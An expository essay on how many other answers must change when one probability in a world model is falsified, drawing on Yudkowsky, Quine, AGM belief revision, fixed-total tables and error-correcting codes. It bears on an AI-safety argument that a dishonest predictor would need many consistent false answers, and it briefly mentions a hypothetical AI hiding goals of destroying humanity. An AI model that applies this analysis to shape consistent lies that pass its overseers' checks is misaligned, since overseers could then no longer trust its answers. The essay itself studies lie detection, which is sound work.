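# How Far One Falsified Probability Spreads Through a Connected World Model

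## The argument that one falsehood forces others

A world model is a system that assigns probabilities to many statements about the world and to their combinations. A weather service's forecasting program is a narrow world model, while a large language model or a person's whole stock of beliefs is a broad one. A query is a question that someone asks a world model, such as how likely frost is tonight given a clear sky. The answer is a probability, possibly conditional on other statements. Because the statements depend on one another, the answers must be consistent. If somebody falsifies one answer, it may be inconsistent with others, and the question is how many of those must change to restore consistency. Philosophers, logicians and statisticians have worked on versions of this question for decades, and it now also matters to a proposal for making AI systems safe.

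The informal argument that one falsehood forces many others starts from ordinary lying. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives an example in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. Someone asks where a companion has been, and the companion falsely claims to have been on a business trip. Asked what the trip was about, the companion says it must stay secret because it concerns negotiations with a major client. The questioner is delighted that the firm trusts the companion with such work and offers to call the boss to say thank you, so the companion has to claim that the boss is out of the office. The first lie has now led to two more, and the latest is about the whereabouts of a person the liar does not control.

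The dialogue rests on a three-step argument. Events leave marks on other events. An observer who knows enough can reason back from the marks to the events that left them. A liar cannot list all the marks beforehand, so a true fact the liar never thought to falsify may contradict the story.

Yudkowsky calls the tie between an event and the marks it leaves "entanglement." In another essay, *What is Evidence?*, he distinguishes this from entanglement in physics. Two things are entangled in his sense when cause and effect leave them in correlated states, so that one carries information about the other. It is not enough for one to influence the other. A machine that beeps when you type in the winning lottery numbers is no help if it also beeps for losing numbers. In a broader sense, entanglement includes logical as well as causal ties, and two statements are entangled whenever learning one changes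 what you should believe about the other.

Such a tie may not show up when statements are compared two at a time. A commenter on *What is Evidence?* imagines two cards face down from a shuffled deck, and a monument that will be built on the Moon if and only if their colours match. If you turn over the right-hand card and it is red, the chance of a monument is still 25/51. Once you also turn over the left-hand card, the monument is either certain or impossible. A liar who checked a false claim against other facts one at a time would miss this kind of tie.

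Yudkowsky illustrates the observer's part in the argument with a pebble. If he tells a geologist that it came from the beach at Half Moon Bay, the geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, or too little worn. His point is that he does not know which signs would give him away. A follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology*, reports a correction to his suspicion that a geologist could catch someone passing off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble. A geologist replied that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so the lie would have worked, though a mountain pebble would have given the liar away. Yudkowsky takes this as one more example of how little a liar knows about the links between facts, but it is an equally good example of a link he expected that did not exist.

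The claim that liars cannot list every consequence has some experimental support. Vrij and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, separately interviewed pairs of people about a restaurant lunch that some pairs had really had together and others had invented. The liars' accounts matched less well than the truth-tellers' only when the interviewer asked unexpected questions about the order of events or the position of things, or asked for a drawing of the restaurant. The researchers could classify up to 80% of people correctly by how well those responses matched. In *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times*, liars memorised a false identity card until they could recall it perfectly, then faced questions about facts that follow from the card, such as the zodiac sign for the false birth date or the postcode for the false address. They needed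 more effort and time than people telling the truth, who can give their own star sign without thinking. Both experiments used small, closed lies told in a laboratory. They support the point about preparation but do not show how many consequences a lie has.

### How much hangs together

Yudkowsky hedges more than his title suggests. A penny on Earth physically affects the Moon's motion, accelerating it by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared by his estimate. (That fits a one-gram coin; a modern US cent pulls about two and a half times as hard, which is still far too weak to detect.) But no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails, because quantum uncertainty and thermal noise swamp the effect. Noticeable entanglements are much rarer than physical influences, and only the noticeable ones make up what he half-jokingly calls the Great Web of Causality.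 He also grants, twice, that many lies never come to light. He draws the mild practical conclusion that honesty and silence both expose you less than lying does to risks you don't know you are taking.

In the comments, Nominull pointed out that a great many lies survive because people do not care enough to check. Yudkowsky replied that people underrate honesty because its benefits lie in unknown unknowns and rare, extreme events. Another commenter challenged the pebble example. Gravity inside a pebble is so much weaker than the electromagnetic forces holding it together that almost the same pebble could exist under a very different law of gravity. Even Newton's second law could be wrong in a way that changed the history of the galaxies but left the pebble as it is. The commenter concluded that it is easy to overestimate how entangled things are.

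Others gave examples of lies that leave nothing to check. A person can lie about the motive for a past action, especially if the motive was vague to begin with and the lie is more plausible than the truth. One commenter imagined an AI that has rewritten its own goals and falsely denies that the new ones involve destroying humanity. The commenter saw no way to catch this lie until the AI was actively pursuing that goal.

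The objection that people seldom check matters for whether liars get caught, but it has little to do with how many answers must change. Answers are consistent or inconsistent whether or not anyone checks them, and a computer program can ask a world model thousands of questions. The other objections are more serious because they concern the connections between facts. A law of physics ought to be about as connected as a fact can be, yet an ordinary object might look the same under several different laws. An AI's goal matters enormously but may have almost no visible consequences for a while. A fact's importance is therefore a poor guide to how closely it is connected to other facts, and its generality may be a worse guide than it seems.

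### Quine's fabric of belief

Long before this exchange, W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) described all our supposed knowledge, from casual geography to mathematics and logic, as a man-made fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, we must change the truth values of some statements, and because statements are logically connected, we must then change others too. This picture is usually called the web of belief, after the title of a later book by Quine and J. S. Ullian.

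So far this agrees with Yudkowsky, but Quine adds that there is "much latitude of choice" about which statements to change. You can keep any statement if you adjust enough elsewhere, for example by pleading hallucination or, in an extreme case, by amending a law of logic. The statements that describe the connections can also be revised, so someone who re-evaluates one statement can then re-evaluate either the statements connected to it or the connection itself.

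Quine and Ullian, in *The Web of Belief* (1978), illustrate the choice with a murder case that has three suspects. Abbott's alibi is the register of a respectable hotel in Albany. Babbitt's brother-in-law vouches for him. Cabot says he was watching a ski meet, but we have only his word for it. So we believe that Abbott and Babbitt are innocent and that one of the three did it. Then television footage shows Cabot at the ski meet. Our beliefs now contradict one another, so we have to give up at least one. We can give up Babbitt's innocence, and with it our trust in his brother-in-law. Or we can give up the belief that the murderer is one of the three, and with it the belief that nobody else stood to gain. Quine and Ullian think it most reasonable, on this evidence, to suspend judgement on both. Revision spreads from a belief to whatever supported it, and in this case it soon stops, leaving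 Abbott's alibi unaffected under all three options.

Quine does not say how far a change to one statement spreads in general. His example of a local repair is the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street, which we might give up together with related statements on the same topic and not much else. He places physics, logic and ontology near the centre of the network. He defines a central statement as one with little preferential connection to any particular sense experience, and a peripheral statement as one we would in practice be likely to revise when a particular experience goes against us. This definition does not say that central statements have the most connections to other statements, so it does not imply that a falsehood at the centre must spread everywhere. Quine also thinks we naturally tend to disturb the system as little as possible, which is a reason to expect repairs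 to stay small where they can.

Quine's famous remark that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science does not settle the matter either. Sander Verhaegh recounts in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that Quine later regretted the strength of that statement and wrote instead of "chunks" of science, clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable. Verhaegh argues that Quine had changed his emphasis but not his mind. On either reading, the thesis is about testing. A failed prediction counts against a whole cluster of statements, and logic alone cannot identify which one is false. This does not imply that rejecting one statement forces us to revise all the others.

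### Three ways to falsify a probability

In the dialogue, the boss is an independent witness. When a world model answers every query itself, an examiner has no such witness, because the answers about the trip, the client and the boss all come from that model. The examiner can still check whether the answers agree with one another and compare some of them with the world. The results depend on what "falsifying" means, and the word covers at least three different acts.

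In the earlier business trip example, the world model has good evidence that there was no trip, so it gives the trip a probability of 0.05. The probability that the employer has travel receipts is 0.95 if there was a trip and 0.02 if there wasn't, which makes the overall probability of receipts about 0.07. If somebody then raises the trip's reported probability to 0.90 to make it look likely, the trip becomes a shaded proposition, which is a statement whose reported probability has moved away from what the model's evidence supports.

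| | Trip | Receipts, given a trip | Receipts, given no trip | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Misreported answer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Changed belief | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Changed link | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Misreporting changes the model's answer about the trip to 0.90 but leaves its belief at 0.05. Three queries are enough to expose this. If the chance of a trip is 0.90 and the chance of receipts given a trip is 0.95, the chance of receipts must be at least 0.855, but the model answers 0.07. To hide the misreport, the model must also falsify its answer about receipts, and then perhaps its answer about what the accounts department paid out. This is the predicament in Yudkowsky's dialogue. The liar can't list every consequence of the lie, and so may miss one that exposes it.

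A changed belief works differently. The model treats the 0.90 as correct and recalculates whatever depends on it, so nobody has to list the consequences. Here, 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02 gives about 0.86. But the evidence still points to 0.05, and more keeps arriving. In *Truth and Advantage*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares imagines trying to keep an AI from noticing that the Earth is round. This is easy while the AI knows little. Once it learns some trigonometry, how shadows work and where Alexandria and Syene are on a map, it can deduce that the Earth is round and work out its circumference. If that route is blocked, it will find another. Soares offers this as an illustration and has no experiment behind it, but it shows a real difference, which is that a false belief lasts only if nothing the system later learns overturns it.

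The last row of the table keeps the trip likely and the receipts unlikely by changing the link between them. If this employer does not keep receipts, the missing receipts no longer count against the trip, and the answer about them can stay honest. (Philosophers of science would call this altering an auxiliary assumption.) *Dark Side Epistemology* gives a larger example. Yudkowsky writes that to persuade a biologist that a designer made humans, you would have to lie about the retina, the architecture of the brain, the way proteins hold together and so on. Most creationists instead misstate the theory of evolution, the general law that connects all those facts, and then misstate what scientists mean by calling something a theory. This lets them tell far fewer lies about particular facts. But a link is usually a general statement, so changing it affects other claims too. For example, if the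 employer keeps no receipts, there should be none for anyone else's trips either.

The designers of one kind of AI have a practical reason to want to know how many other falsehoods one falsehood forces. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor, a system without goals that is part of a proposed Scientist AI. It answers queries with estimated Bayesian probabilities, which are worked out from a starting estimate and the evidence. A guardrail would use its estimates of harm to decide which answers to release, so a Predictor that underestimated harm could let something dangerous through. The paper's argument covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, those that take many departures from the honest answers or very large ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that to cause such a harm, a Predictor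 would have to issue many false assurances of safety, each consistent with the others and with whatever cover story explains them, and that few of the possible Predictors would do that. This looks plausible if one false assurance requires hundreds of other false answers, but if it requires only a few or none, the argument needs other support.

Two claims need testing. The first is that an isolated fact, such as one about the brick houses on Elm Street, the origin of a driveway pebble, or a private motive, can be falsified without changing much else. The second is that falsifying a densely connected fact forces a near-total rewrite, so that anyone who denies evolution or the roundness of the Earth must, to stay consistent, falsify most of the world model's other answers. Yudkowsky comes closest to asserting the second claim when he says that a biologist would have to hear lies about "almost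 every facet of the organism". But his statement is only about organisms, and most questions one can ask a world model are about something else.

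## Counting the answers that must change

One claim is that little else has to change, and the other is that nearly everything does. Neither amount is defined until we choose which answers to count. Counting every statement that anyone could put to the world model barely distinguishes a small falsehood from a large one, though it might seem the most neutral choice.

### Counting every statement

Suppose today's weather can be hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. These three facts combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so the weather has eight possible states. A statement such as "it is hot or it is not windy" is true in some of these states and false in the rest. If we count statements that are true in exactly the same states as one statement, each distinct statement corresponds to a list of eight true-or-false entries, one for each state. There are 2^8 = 256 such lists. In general, n yes-or-no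 facts give 2^n states and 2^(2^n) distinct statements. With ten facts, the number of distinct statements has 309 digits.

If the true state is S and a liar wants the world model to describe a different state, T, exactly half of all statements must change their truth value. We can show this by pairing each statement with the one that has the opposite truth value in S and the same truth value in every other state. The two statements in a pair agree in T and disagree in S, so exactly one of them changes between S and T. With three facts, 128 of the 256 statements change.

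The proof does not depend on how different S and T are. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, a model that gets only the temperature wrong gives 128 wrong answers, the same number as a model that gets all three facts wrong. The physicist Satosi Watanabe used the same mathematics in 1969 to argue that any two distinct objects share as many properties as any other two, unless we first decide that some properties matter more than others.

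The result for probabilities is even less helpful. Suppose the probability of state S changes even slightly. The two statements in a pair differ only in whether they include S, so their probabilities differ by exactly the probability of S. At least one of those two probabilities must therefore change, which means that at least half of all statements change in probability. By this count, slightly falsifying the probability that there are brick houses on Elm Street changes the probabilities of at least half the statements the model can represent. Most of these statements are compounds that nobody would ask about, such as "there are brick houses on Elm Street if and only if it is raining in Lima", and many of the changes may be tiny.

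### Miller's weather

The obvious response is to count only the basic facts, so that getting the temperature wrong is one error and getting all of them wrong is three. Philosophers have argued over this proposal while debating what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another.

Karl Popper first tried to measure closeness to the truth by comparing a theory's true and false consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) recounts. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. For example, every complete but false weather report has 128 logical consequences among the 256 statements, and 64 of them are true. Tichý proposed counting errors about the basic facts instead. Miller objected that the count depends on which facts we call basic.

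Miller's example introduces two new weather words. The weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Somebody who knows whether a day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, and vice versa, so the two vocabularies can describe the same eight states.

| Weather reported | Hot, rainy, windy? | Errors | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan? | Errors |
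|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

A report that is wrong only about the temperature makes one error in the ordinary vocabulary and three in the new one. A report that is wrong about everything makes three errors in the ordinary vocabulary and one in the new one. Logic alone does not favour either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial to us because we define it using "hot" and "rainy", but a native speaker of the other language could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and call our word artificial.

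A realist can reply that nature divides into hot and cold, wet and dry, but not into Minnesotan and non-Minnesotan. If so, we must know which divisions are real before we can count errors, and that may be harder to find out than what the weather is. Tichý, more radically, denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities at all. If a possibility is partly defined by which others lie next to it, then two states that differ in one respect cannot be the same pair as two that differ in three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this less than satisfying, because people who used different vocabularies could then no longer compare their theories. The philosopher Barnes looks for a measure of progress that stays the same when a theory is translated, based on how close the theory comes to the right causal explanation.

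This dispute is about whether one theory is objectively nearer the truth than another. Someone examining a world model needs much less. The examiner can accept that the count depends on the questions, so long as nobody changes the questions after seeing the answers. (The logician Rohit Parikh, who worked on dividing beliefs into separate topics, also remarks on alternative vocabularies.)

### Reach

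To measure the reach of a shaded proposition, we fix in advance a set of queries, a threshold for how far an answer must move before it counts and, where needed, a weight for each query. Reach is the number of queries q in the set for which |P′(q) − P(q)| is greater than the threshold, where P(q) is the honest answer and P′(q) is the answer after the shading. If the queries are weighted, reach is the sum of the weights of the queries that pass the threshold.

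A longer list of queries can reveal changed answers that a shorter one misses, as the business trip example shows. With the four queries in the earlier table and a threshold of 0.10, changing the model's belief moves the answers about the trip and the receipts, so the reach is 2. Changing the link instead also gives a reach of 2, though one of the two answers is different. Suppose the list also includes a fifth query, about receipts for a colleague's trip. If the changed link is that this employer keeps no receipts, that answer moves too and the link's reach rises to 3, while the belief's reach stays at 2.

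A list of queries can also exaggerate the reach. Twenty rewordings of the question about receipts would add twenty to the count without adding information. Weighting each query by how often people ask it helps, because the rewordings then share the weight that one question had. A similar problem arose in the debate on closeness to the truth, where critics of Popper complained that counting every consequence meant a lot of double counting. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner proposed counting only relevant consequences: basic statements, their negations, and "or" statements built from these. They later gave the consequences weights and added them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works only for a finite set of consequences. An examiner's list of queries is finite, though it still depends on somebody's vocabulary. The threshold for counting an answer as changed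 also needs care, since a move from 0.001 to 0.01 can matter more than one from 0.50 to 0.55.

A liar can restore consistency after one falsehood in different ways, some of which change more answers than others. The forced minimum is the smallest number of answers that any consistent repair changes. Nobody can calculate it for a large language model, but it is known exactly for some tables of numbers and some error-correcting codes, where we can write down every constraint. These are only simplified models of a learned world model, where most ties between facts are loose and probabilistic rather than strict, and nobody has a list of them.

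### Tables with fixed totals

Suppose a firm has published what each department spent on travel over three months, in thousands of euros.

| | January | February | March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 30 | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Research | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| Legal | 5 | 18 | 17 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 50 | 160 |

Somebody who lowers the Sales figure for January from 30 to 20 without changing the totals must falsify three other figures too. Raising Sales in February from 12 to 22 restores the Sales row total, and raising Research in January from 25 to 35 restores the January column total. The February and Research totals are then each 10 too high, and lowering Research in February from 20 to 10 corrects both.

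No repair can change fewer than four cells. If one cell in a row or column changes and the total stays the same, at least one other cell in that row or column must change too. The January column therefore has at least two changed cells, in different rows, and each of those rows must also have at least two.

The same reasoning works for tables with more directions. Suppose the firm also breaks the figures down by type of expense and fixes the sum along every line of cells in each of the three directions. The line through the altered cell in the new direction contains at least two changed cells, each in a different two-way layer. Each of those layers needs at least four changes, so the whole table needs at least eight. Each further direction doubles the minimum, so a table with d directions needs at least 2^d changes. That many is enough if the figures can be raised or lowered as needed, because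 alternately raising and lowering the corners of a box by the same amount leaves every sum unchanged. Statisticians call the eight-cell change a basic move, as in *Connecting Tables with Allowing Negative Cell Counts* (2022).

Whether four forced changes amount to a near-total rewrite depends on the size of the table. In a two-by-two table, they alter every cell. In a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, they alter 0.04% of the cells. A table with ten dimensions and two categories in each has 1,024 cells, and altering one forces all the others to change. With ten categories in each dimension, the table has ten billion cells, and altering one still means that at least 1,024 cells must change.

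Quine would ask why the totals should stay fixed. If the totals can also be falsified, the liar can lower Sales in January and leave the other eight cells alone, but must also lower the Sales total, the January total and the grand total. The liar can therefore choose which numbers to falsify, but still has to change four.

Statistical offices face this problem because a single cell can reveal one company's figures. If they hide only that cell, readers may be able to recover it by subtraction. According to sdcTools' handbook chapter *Magnitude tabular data*, a hidden cell in a two-way table is safe from exact recovery only if it lies on a loop of hidden cells that runs alternately along rows and columns. The shortest such loop has four cells, the same four that a liar would need to change.

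Statistical offices can also publish a false figure on purpose and adjust the others to fit, which is called controlled tabular adjustment. The software searches for the table closest to the true one in which every sum still adds up, each confidential cell is a safe distance from its real value, and no cell changes too much. Buck's *Compiling FIGARO* describes how Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, does this for tables of which industries supply and use which products. Eurostat first adds noise to the confidential totals, rescaling so that the overall sums stay the same. It then decides whether each confidential cell should go up or down, because leaving that choice to the software would make the calculation too slow for millions of cells. Finally, the software minimises the weighted sum of all the changes, with heavier weights on the cells that can be published.

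In the median case, 98.18% of the publishable cells moved by less than 1,000 euros. In the worst case, the share was 94.89%. This is in effect a measurement of reach, with the publishable cells as the queries and 1,000 euros as the threshold. It covers many falsehoods at once, and they disturbed few of the other figures, partly because confidential cells can absorb one another's changes. The shares may be somewhat inflated, because cells that are zero stay zero by rule. Buck excludes zeros when measuring changes to small confidential cells, to avoid inflating the result, but mentions no such exclusion for these shares.

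Some cells are much harder to disguise. Buck gives the example of an industry whose published total of 100,000 consists of two products, worth 99,990 and 10. Even a slight change to the large figure would multiply or wipe out the small one, so Eurostat masks such dominant cells less. Only one other cell in that industry has to change, but the disguise is difficult because that change is so large relative to the cell's value.

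Finding a repair can also be hard. De Loera and Onn (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Three-Way Statistical Tables* that deciding whether any three-way table fits a given set of line sums is computationally intractable in general, even when one side of the table has only three categories. The cells in these tables are counts that can't go below zero, so a simple box of eight changes may not be available. A liar may therefore be unable to find a repair even when it requires only a few changes.

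### The pattern of constraints

Adding a constraint to the travel table does not always increase the number of cells the liar must change. Suppose everyone knows that Sales and Research together spent 55 in January. The four-cell repair still works, because it lowered one of those figures by 10 and raised the other by 10. Suppose instead that everyone knows that Sales in January and Research in February add up to 50. The four-cell repair fails, because it lowered both. If Sales in January falls by 10, Research in February must rise by 10. Restoring the totals of the two rows and two columns then takes four more cells. No cell can restore both a row and a column, because at the other two cells where these rows and columns cross, one total needs an increase and the other a decrease. The forced minimum therefore rises from four cells to six.

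In both cases the extra constraint fixes the sum of two cells, and only their position differs. Hara (2007), in *Markov Bases for Two-way Subtable Sum Problems*, found the same contrast when studying which small changes are enough to get from any permitted table to any other. In a three-by-three table, four-cell changes are enough when the two cells with a fixed sum are in the same column, but not when they are on the diagonal.

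Locking cells can have a much larger effect. If the three diagonal cells of a three-by-three table are locked, each row and column has only two cells that can move. Altering one of these forces a change in the other movable cell in its row, then in the other movable cell in that cell's column, and so on until all six have changed. If a table with 100 rows and 100 columns has two movable cells in each row and column, arranged in a single loop, altering one forces all 200 to change. If every cell could move, four changes would be enough. The number of constraints on a cell does not explain the difference, because each cell belongs to one row and one column in both tables. *Markov bases and subbases for bounded contingency tables* (2009) summarises work by Satoshi Aoki and Akimichi Takemura showing that loops like these are exactly the extra changes that tables with locked cells can require.

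### Answer sheets as codewords

Engineers who send data over noisy lines add redundant digits and set rules for valid messages so that small changes can be detected. *A Short Course on Error-Correcting Codes* (Blaum, 2019) calls the valid messages codewords. The minimum distance of a code is the smallest number of digits in which two codewords differ. If we think of a world model's yes-or-no answers as a string of ones and zeros, the consistent strings are the codewords, and the minimum distance is the smallest number of answers that anyone can change without breaking the rules.

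A digit that appears in no rule can change alone. One such digit reduces the minimum distance of the whole code to 1, however tightly the rules constrain the others. One isolated fact does the same to a world model, so the minimum distance describes only the easiest lie. To learn how hard it is to falsify a particular answer, we have to look at the codewords that differ in the digit for that answer.

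The simplest rule is a parity check, which requires the number of ones in some group of digits to be even. If one check covers the whole string, changing a digit forces a change in one other. Richard Hamming's (7,4) code, from 1950, has seven digits and three checks:

- Digits 1, 3, 5 and 7 contain an even number of ones.
- Digits 2, 3, 6 and 7 contain an even number of ones.
- Digits 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain an even number of ones.

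Changing digit 3 breaks the first two checks, and changing digits 1 and 2 as well repairs them, for a total of three changes. No digit can change alone, because every digit belongs to at least one check. Two changes would work only if both digits belonged to exactly the same checks, and no two digits here do. The forced minimum is three for every digit, and there are always exactly three ways to achieve it. For digit 3, the liar can change digits 1 and 2, 4 and 7, or 5 and 6.

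That minimum assumes the liar chooses the codeword closest to the honest sheet. A liar who instead picks at random from all 16 codewords of the Hamming code will change three and a half of the seven digits on average, because each digit is a one in exactly half of the codewords.

Tables of ones and zeros with a parity check on every line form what engineers call a product code. *Successive Cancellation Decoding of Single Parity-Check Product Codes* (2020) describes these codes for tables with any number of dimensions, d. The argument about travel expenses applies here too, so the minimum distance, which is the fewest digits that must change to turn one valid table into another, is 2^d. In a three-dimensional table, each digit belongs to three checks and the minimum distance is eight, however long the sides are.

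In the early 1960s Robert Gallager studied codes in which each digit also belongs to only a few checks, but the digits in each check are chosen largely at random. He showed that if each digit belongs to three checks and each check covers six digits, then almost all long codes of this kind have a minimum distance of at least about 2.3% of the length. Doubling the number of digits doubles the number that must change, even though each digit still belongs to only three checks. If each digit belongs to only two checks and each check covers at least three digits, the minimum distance grows far more slowly, at most in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

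A thousand separate tables, each six by six by six, hold 216,000 digits in total. As in Gallager's code, each digit belongs to three checks and each check covers six digits. A liar who changes one digit can satisfy all the checks again by changing seven more in the same table, because changes at the eight corners of a small box can together satisfy every check they affect. In a typical Gallager code of the same length, the liar would have to change about 5,000 digits, because each repair tends to disturb checks in a new part of the code, which then need repairs of their own.

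## Logical dependence in belief-revision theory

In a table with fixed totals or an error-correcting code, the rules stay fixed while the entries change. A believer's rules are themselves beliefs and, as Quine pointed out, can also change. Belief-revision theory, a branch of logic, studies how people should change their beliefs to stay consistent when they accept a new sentence. Logicians usually assume that the believer has good reason to accept the sentence, but the mathematics works the same way if it is false, so the theory also applies to a world model that adjusts its other beliefs to fit a planted falsehood. In the classical theory, the believer accepts a sentence, rejects it or has no opinion, and doesn't assign it a probability.

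### The AGM postulates

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard version of belief-revision theory in 1985, and logicians call it AGM after their initials. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still describes it as the field's "gold standard".

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a belief set, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Let K be the belief set, A the new sentence, and Cn(X) the set of all consequences of X. K + A is Cn(K ∪ {A}), the result of adding A to K and drawing all the consequences, without checking for contradictions. K ∗ A is the revised belief set, which must satisfy six basic postulates.

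| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K ∗ A = Cn(K ∗ A) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| 2 | A ∈ K ∗ A | The believer accepts the news. |
| 3 | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A | Nothing enters except the news and what follows from it and the old beliefs. |
| 4 | If ¬A ∉ K, then K + A ⊆ K ∗ A | If the news contradicts nothing, every old belief stays. |
| 5 | If A is consistent, so is K ∗ A | Consistent news leads to consistent beliefs. |
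| 6 | If A and B are equivalent, K ∗ A = K ∗ B | The wording of the news makes no difference. |

If A is consistent with K, postulates 3 and 4 together require the believer simply to add A. If A contradicts K, postulate 4 does not apply and postulate 3 rules nothing out, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. The other four postulates require the result to be consistent and to include A, but they do not determine which old beliefs to drop.

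Parikh's *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (1999) illustrates this with two imaginary countries. You believe that Saturnia is hot and Urania is cold, and then discover that they have very similar climates. You can't keep both beliefs, but consistency gives you no reason to drop one rather than the other.

The postulates even permit what Parikh calls the trivial update. The believer adds the news if it is consistent with the old beliefs, and otherwise throws away all the old beliefs and keeps only the news and its consequences, so K ∗ A = Cn(A). Someone who revised this way would, on learning that Urania was warm after all, also forget the capital of France. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) point out in *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* that the trivial update also satisfies the two supplementary postulates, which cover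 news that comes in two parts. AGM therefore allows a total rewrite whenever news contradicts the old beliefs, but never requires one.

A cautious believer can arrive at the trivial update naturally, though it may sound perverse. In Parikh's example, someone believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, then meets Susan and finds that she is not beautiful. Before adding this news, the believer must stop believing that Susan is beautiful. Barbara's wealth and Susan's beauty give four possible states, and the original beliefs allow only the one in which Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful. The believer must now also allow at least one state in which Susan isn't beautiful. If Barbara is rich in that state, the belief that she is rich survives. If she is poor in it, the believer loses that belief but keeps "Barbara is rich if and only if Susan is beautiful".

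Each repair keeps four of the eight statements in the belief set, so counting statements does not help to choose between them either. Makinson's *Propositional Relevance through Letter-Sharing* uses the same pattern to show that under AGM, a believer can lose a belief unrelated to the news even while giving up as little as possible. A believer who sees no reason to prefer one repair might keep only what the two have in common, which is that Barbara is rich if Susan is beautiful. That conditional implies nothing about Barbara once Susan turns out not to be beautiful, so the believer ends up with no opinion about whether Barbara is rich, just as under the trivial update.

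### Splitting beliefs by topic

Parikh wanted a revision rule that would preserve the belief that Barbara is rich. He had beliefs about where his children were, the state of his teeth and a coming election in India, and he observed that a mistake about his children should not change his beliefs about the election. To make this exact, he used letters for simple statements and divided the letters into groups. A division into groups L1, L2 and so on splits a belief set K if K = Cn(A1, A2, …), where A1 uses only letters from L1, A2 only letters from L2, and so on. Any belief that connects different groups then follows from what the believer holds about each group separately.

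He proved that every belief set K has a unique finest splitting, one that divides the letters at least as far as any other splitting does. The proof uses the fact that if a division splits K, you can combine the truth values of the first group's letters in one state consistent with K with those of the remaining letters in another, and the result will also be consistent with K. If this mixing works for each of two divisions, it also works for the finer division you get by applying both at once. Two different finest splittings would therefore combine into one finer than either.

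Parikh also needed a way to determine what new information is about. "Barbara is rich, and Susan is beautiful or she isn't" mentions Susan but is only about Barbara, since the clause about Susan is true either way. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) treats a sentence's topic as the smallest vocabulary in which an equivalent sentence can be written. Every sentence has exactly one such vocabulary. If there were two, Craig interpolation, a standard theorem of logic, would supply an equivalent sentence using only the letters they shared, and those letters would form a smaller vocabulary than either.

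With these pieces, Parikh stated axiom P. Suppose K = Cn(B, C), where B and C use letters from separate groups, and the news A uses only letters from B's group. Then

K ∗ A = (Cn(B) ∗′ A) + C,

where ∗′ is revision within B's group. In words, the believer revises the part that the news is about and carries over the rest unchanged. This rules out the trivial update, since Barbara has to stay rich.

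Parikh's main theorem is that at least one way of revising satisfies both axiom P and the six basic postulates. He proves it by describing one. If the news contradicts K, this method discards the beliefs about every group in the finest splitting that shares a letter with the smallest vocabulary needed to state the news. It then adds the news in their place and keeps everything else.

His example has three beliefs: P, Q-or-R, and S. P could stand for "the companion was away", Q for "the boss approved a hotel bill", R for "the boss approved a train ticket", and S for "the boss was at work". The finest splitting is {P}, {Q, R}, {S}. The believer then learns that the companion was not away (not-P) and that the boss did not approve a hotel bill (not-Q). This news shares letters with the first two groups, so Parikh's method discards P and Q-or-R and adds the news. The news shares no letters with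 the third group, so any method that obeys axiom P must keep S.

The believer did not have to give up Q-or-R, which is consistent with the news. A believer who kept it would conclude that the boss approved a train ticket. Axiom P limits how far the loss of beliefs spreads between groups, but it does not prevent unnecessary losses within a group.

Kourousias and Makinson (2007), in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*, strengthened the theorem by proving that a finest splitting exists even with infinitely many letters. They also showed that applying AGM's operations to beliefs in their finest split form protects irrelevant beliefs. Parikh had left out the two supplementary postulates because he found them unconvincing, but Aravanis and colleagues report a later proof that axiom P is consistent with all eight AGM postulates. They also distinguish two readings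 of the axiom. Under the weak reading, irrelevant beliefs stay unchanged but may influence how the others change. The strong reading also rules out that influence.

### What a link does

If a belief connects S to Q, learning that Q is false should call S into question. Suppose the believer also thinks that if the boss was at work, the boss approved a hotel bill (S → Q). S and this conditional together imply Q, so on learning that Q is false, the believer must give up either S or the conditional.

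Axiom P still protects S. S and S → Q imply Q, so the belief set is now Cn(P, Q, S), and its finest splitting puts each letter in its own group. Revision must therefore keep S and give up the link S → Q. Once the believer accepts both S and Q, the belief set doesn't record whether anything really connects them, because a belief set that contains Q also contains every conditional that ends in Q, such as "if the boss was at work, Q" or "if it rained in Lima, Q".

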